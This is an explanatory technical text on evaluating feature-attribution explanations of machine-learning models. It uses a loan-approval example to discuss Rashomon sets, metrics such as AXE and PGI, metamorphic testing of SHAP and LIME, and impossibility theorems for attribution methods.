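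If the predictions barely differ, a developer can't tell from test results which model uses income and which uses savings, and has to rely on explanations. The difference matters if the lender starts to serve retired people with low incomes and high savings, because one model will reject applicants whom the other approves. The Rashomon set is the hardest case for model dependence because a metric should favour income for one model and savings for the other, although their outputs on the existing data are almost the same.

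### One reference for the whole set

Rawal and colleagues argue that a fixed reference hides such differences, because an explainer scores best by returning that reference for every model in the set. This is true of planted references. If the lender's evaluator had planted income as the answer, an attribution to income would score best even for the model that uses only savings.

The argument is much weaker for coefficients, because a linear model that uses only income and one that uses only savings have different top coefficients. The coefficient reference therefore differs between models that use different features, which is the case that should worry an auditor most.

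### Identical predictions give identical AXE scores

AXE has trouble with this case. Suppose the lender records every applicant's income twice, once as declared on the form and once as verified by a bank, and the two figures are equal for everyone in the data. One model approves anyone with a declared income above 0.5, and the other does the same with verified income, so both models make the same predictions on this data.

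AXE takes only these predictions from the model, so it gives any set of attributions the same score for both models. The table uses the seven applicants from the earlier AXE example, with the income column duplicated. The AXE values are averages over all seven, and the PGI values are for applicant D, whose income is 0.54.

| Top-ranked feature | AXE, declared-income model | AXE, verified-income model | PGI, declared-income model | PGI, verified-income model |
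|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Verified income | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Debt | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

AXE correctly ranks either income column above debt, but it can't show which income column the model uses. The difference matters a lot to the lender because an applicant who lies about their income can change the prediction of only one of the two models.

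PGI separates the models because it adds noise to one income column at a time. This creates applicants with two different incomes, which no one in the data has. Rawal and colleagues' on-manifold requirement rules out comparisons that use such applicants. The two models' outputs differ only for these artificial applicants, so under the on-manifold requirement a metric must give each attribution the same score for both models. But the 2026 wording of model dependence requires a metric to give better scores to different attributions when models have similar predictions and different internal mechanisms, so no metric can meet both requirements for these two models.

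Their description of AXE is more careful than the requirement. They write that it can "distinguish models from a Rashomon set that make different predictions". This is true, but it leaves out models that make the same predictions, which are the ones we most need explanations to tell apart. They might reply that two models with the same predictions on real data use the same mechanism as far as the data can show, since they describe the disguised models similarly. But the disguised models all use the same protected attribute on real data, while the two income models use different columns.

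When two models' predictions differ only slightly, the correct attribution scores only slightly higher than a wrong one. Suppose the income model and the savings model disagree on 2% of applicants. With a large dataset, an attribution that wrongly puts income first for the savings model would typically have an AXE between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with almost 1 for the correct attribution. By contrast, on the disguised models, the correct attribution scored at least 0.195 higher than the best foil.

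Other metrics have the same limit. Shanklin and colleagues give a general form for many of them, in which the score depends on the model only through its outputs at the explained datapoint and at the points compared with it. If two models have equal outputs at all of those points, any given attribution gets the same score for both. A metric of this form can distinguish the two income models only if those points include applicants whose declared and verified incomes differ.

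An evaluator with access to the models' formulas could also tell them apart. If both models were logistic and each gave the column it doesn't use a coefficient of zero, an attribution that ranks declared income first would have an FA of 1 at $K = 1$ for one model and 0 for the other. FA therefore passes model dependence in this case and AXE doesn't, although Rawal and colleagues list FA as failing it.

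### Do different attributions reflect different behaviour?

Real models rarely have exactly identical features, so it helps to know how much attributions differ within a Rashomon set and whether the models' behaviour differs too. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this on two regression datasets, California house prices (eight features) and red wine quality (eleven features). For each dataset they trained the same pool of 85 candidates from six families, ranging from linear models to neural networks, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. Sixteen models qualified for house prices, all gradient-boosted trees. For wine quality, 27 qualified, including 16 random forests or similar tree models and 11 boosted trees.

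Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering. When nobody knows the correct output of a program, testers check whether its outputs for related inputs stand in the expected relation. Spieker and colleagues shifted the values of features and checked five relations between attributions and model behaviour:

- Shifting the feature with the highest attribution should change the output more than shifting the one with the lowest.
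- If two models have the same top feature, shifting it should move both outputs in the same direction.
- If two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.
- Shifting a feature with an attribution near zero should change neither the output nor the explanation much.
- The effects of shifting the top two features should have about the same ratio as their attributions.

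The table gives the share of violations. For features near zero, it is the share of those features that had a noticeable effect.

| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest attribution | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Same top feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| Attribution near zero | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
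| Ratio of the top two | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| *Model pairs with different top features* | *10%* | *3%* | *12%* | *under 1%* |

Most pairs of models had the same top feature. With LIME, the top feature differed for 3% of pairs on the house-price data and for almost no pairs among the 27 models on the wine data, which came from two families. A metric that uses only the top feature would therefore be able to distinguish almost none of these pairs from LIME's attributions, however sensitive it is to a change of model.

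Where the top features did differ, the models' sensitivities usually did not match. The relation requires two comparisons to hold. If each were an independent coin toss, 75% of the pairs would violate the relation, so the observed violation rate of 66% to 76% is about what chance would produce. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explainer rather than of the models.

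That conclusion is plausible but too strong for SHAP, because shifting a feature tests the model's slope, while SHAP measures how much the feature contributes to the output. For example, at the datapoint (1, 2) with a baseline of zero, two linear models with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5) have exact contributions of (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 1.0), so their top features differ. But the second model is more sensitive to both features, so the pair violates the relation even though both attributions are exact. An evaluator would need to repeat the test with exact slopes to find out how many violations come from errors in the explainer.

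Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer failed, since a feature with a low attribution may still matter through its interaction with others. They also acknowledge that they used 50 test inputs per dataset, and that they chose the size of the shift from preliminary experiments without systematically testing how much it affects the results. The shifts may also have produced unrealistic inputs. They warn against reading LIME's uniform top features as proof that the Rashomon effect is absent. Either one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models, and their experiment can't separate these two possibilities.

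### A hundred networks with different starting weights

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* controlled the differences between models more tightly. The study trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets, about dry beans, breast cancer and radar signals, and 20 larger networks on news articles. All networks for a dataset were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. The Rashomon set for each dataset contained the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, which was nearly all of them except on the radar data, where only 51 of the 100 qualified.

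The networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between pairs of networks was between 0.002 and 0.032, on a scale where 0 means identical output probabilities and 1 means the greatest possible difference.

The study then used five explainers (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME) to explain the same datapoints for both networks in each pair. It included only datapoints for which both networks predicted the same class, and it used four measures of how much the attributions differed. The first two, feature disagreement and sign disagreement, are the counterparts of FA and SA, applied to the top four to eleven features depending on the dataset. The other two are the Euclidean distance between the attributions and the same distance between their absolute values.

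Feature and sign disagreement were high and varied widely in nearly all cases, but the Euclidean distances were often small for gradient-based explainers on the tabular data. Two networks can therefore look alike or very different depending on the measure.

Some of the variation is noise from the explainers. SHAP and LIME rely on random sampling, so the study repeated each explanation ten times for the same network. On the news articles, repeated SHAP runs still differed by an average Euclidean distance of 0.95 with 300 samples, the largest number tried. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their attributions settled. Without repeated runs, an evaluator could mistake this noise for a difference between two models.

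The choice of network also affected which explainers agreed with each other. For each network, the study ranked all ten pairs of explainers from most to least similar, then compared these rankings between networks using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

| Measure | News | Beans | Breast cancer | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature disagreement | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
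| Sign disagreement | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Euclidean distance, absolute values | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

These averages probably overstate the consistency, because they include only correlations with a p-value below 0.05. With ten items, that excludes everything between roughly −0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation for sign disagreement on the bean data is 0.38, which is only possible if some of the remaining correlations are strongly negative. So for some pairs of networks, the rankings of explainer pairs were closer to reversed than to equal. A finding such as "SHAP agrees with LIME more than with the gradient" may hold for one network but not for another that is equally accurate.

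A linear model with two identical columns shows how starting weights can lead equally accurate models to use different features. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how it affects the error. Identical columns get identical adjustments, so the difference between their weights never changes. If the target equals the columns' shared value, the weights must add up to 1 to fit the data exactly. Training therefore moves starting weights of (0.4, −0.1) to (0.75, 0.25) and starting weights of (−0.1, 0.4) to (0.25, 0.75). The two trained models make the same predictions on the data, but their exact gradients rank the features in opposite orders.

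In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize this to rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. If income matters more than savings in one model but less in an equally good one, a ranking that covers both features and stays the same after retraining must contradict one of the models. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP's results over at least 25 retrained models, which leaves interchangeable features roughly tied.

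An average like this may suit someone who wants to learn about the data, but it doesn't describe the specific model that rejected an applicant. An evaluator who used it as the reference would again be comparing every model's attributions with the same reference. Metrics that reward attributions for staying the same after retraining conflict with model dependence for the same reason.

### Attributions that can't answer the question

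So far the question has been whether a metric can separate two models when it scores their attributions. Sometimes the attributions themselves lack the necessary information. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for explainers with two properties. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

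$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and the standard form of Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.5 and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score under two different models. In the rising model, income adds $0.8\,x_{\text{income}}$ to the score. In the peaked model, its effect rises with a slope of 1.2 up to an income of 0.4, then falls with a slope of −0.8. In both models, the effect is 0.40 at an income of 0.5 and 0 at the baseline of zero, so any complete and linear explainer gives income an attribution of 0.40. But an extra 0.05 of income raises the score by 0.04 in the rising model and lowers it by 0.04 in the peaked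 one, so the attribution doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would help.

The theorem generalises the example. Someone looks at a feature's attribution and decides between two descriptions of how the output depends on that feature near the datapoint, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "falling" for any falling model in the class, and specificity the same for "rising". For a complete and linear explainer, every decision rule satisfies

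$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the datapoint and any attribution, some model has that behaviour and that attribution. There are therefore always two models with the same attribution, one rising near the datapoint and the other falling.

The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood, as zero does here, and the class of models must include functions that bend outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The limit also doesn't apply to the gradient for sufficiently small changes, because the gradient isn't complete and measures the local slope directly.

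The peaked model may be a worst case that training rarely produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also average over the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is a random Gaussian number. At $x = 1$, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. This result can fail unless the baseline values average zero, a condition their printed statement omits. For example, with $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

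Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. On five tabular and three image datasets, they trained ten networks with different random seeds to similar accuracy. They tested whether explainers could identify if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To get the true answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every explainer was close to guessing on images.

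### What this means for metrics

The theorem limits what people can learn from an attribution alone. A metric can also use the model's outputs, so it may still distinguish the rising model from the peaked one. For a small shift $I$ in income, explanation infidelity compares the predicted change of $0.4\,I$ with the actual change. The squared error is $0.16\,I^2$ for the rising model and $1.44\,I^2$ for the peaked one, so the same attribution scores nine times worse for the peaked model.

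Other metrics give both models the same score. If the noise is small enough to stay on the same slope, PGI is equal for both because it measures only the size of the change in the prediction, not its direction. Faithfulness correlation replaces features with their baseline values and compares the resulting changes in the prediction with the attributions. If both models also subtract half of the applicant's debt, SHAP's attributions match these changes exactly, so the correlation is 1 in both cases. An explanation can therefore get a perfect faithfulness score without showing whether a higher income would help the applicant.

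The theorem also rules out using exact SHAP attributions, which take a lot of compute, as the reference for neural networks in place of coefficients. The rising and peaked models would then have the same reference at this datapoint, so the agreement metrics would give any given attribution the same score for both models.

A benchmark on logistic regression cannot reveal this problem either, because the peaked model has no linear equivalent. An explainer that passes on logistic models may still do no better than guessing on a neural network, even if its calculations are exact for both.

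Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question and then query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the features do. For the applicant with an income of 0.5, a few queries with slightly higher incomes would show whether a small increase changes the model's output. The lender with two income columns would first have to decide whether to raise both, because raising only one creates an applicant unlike any in its data.
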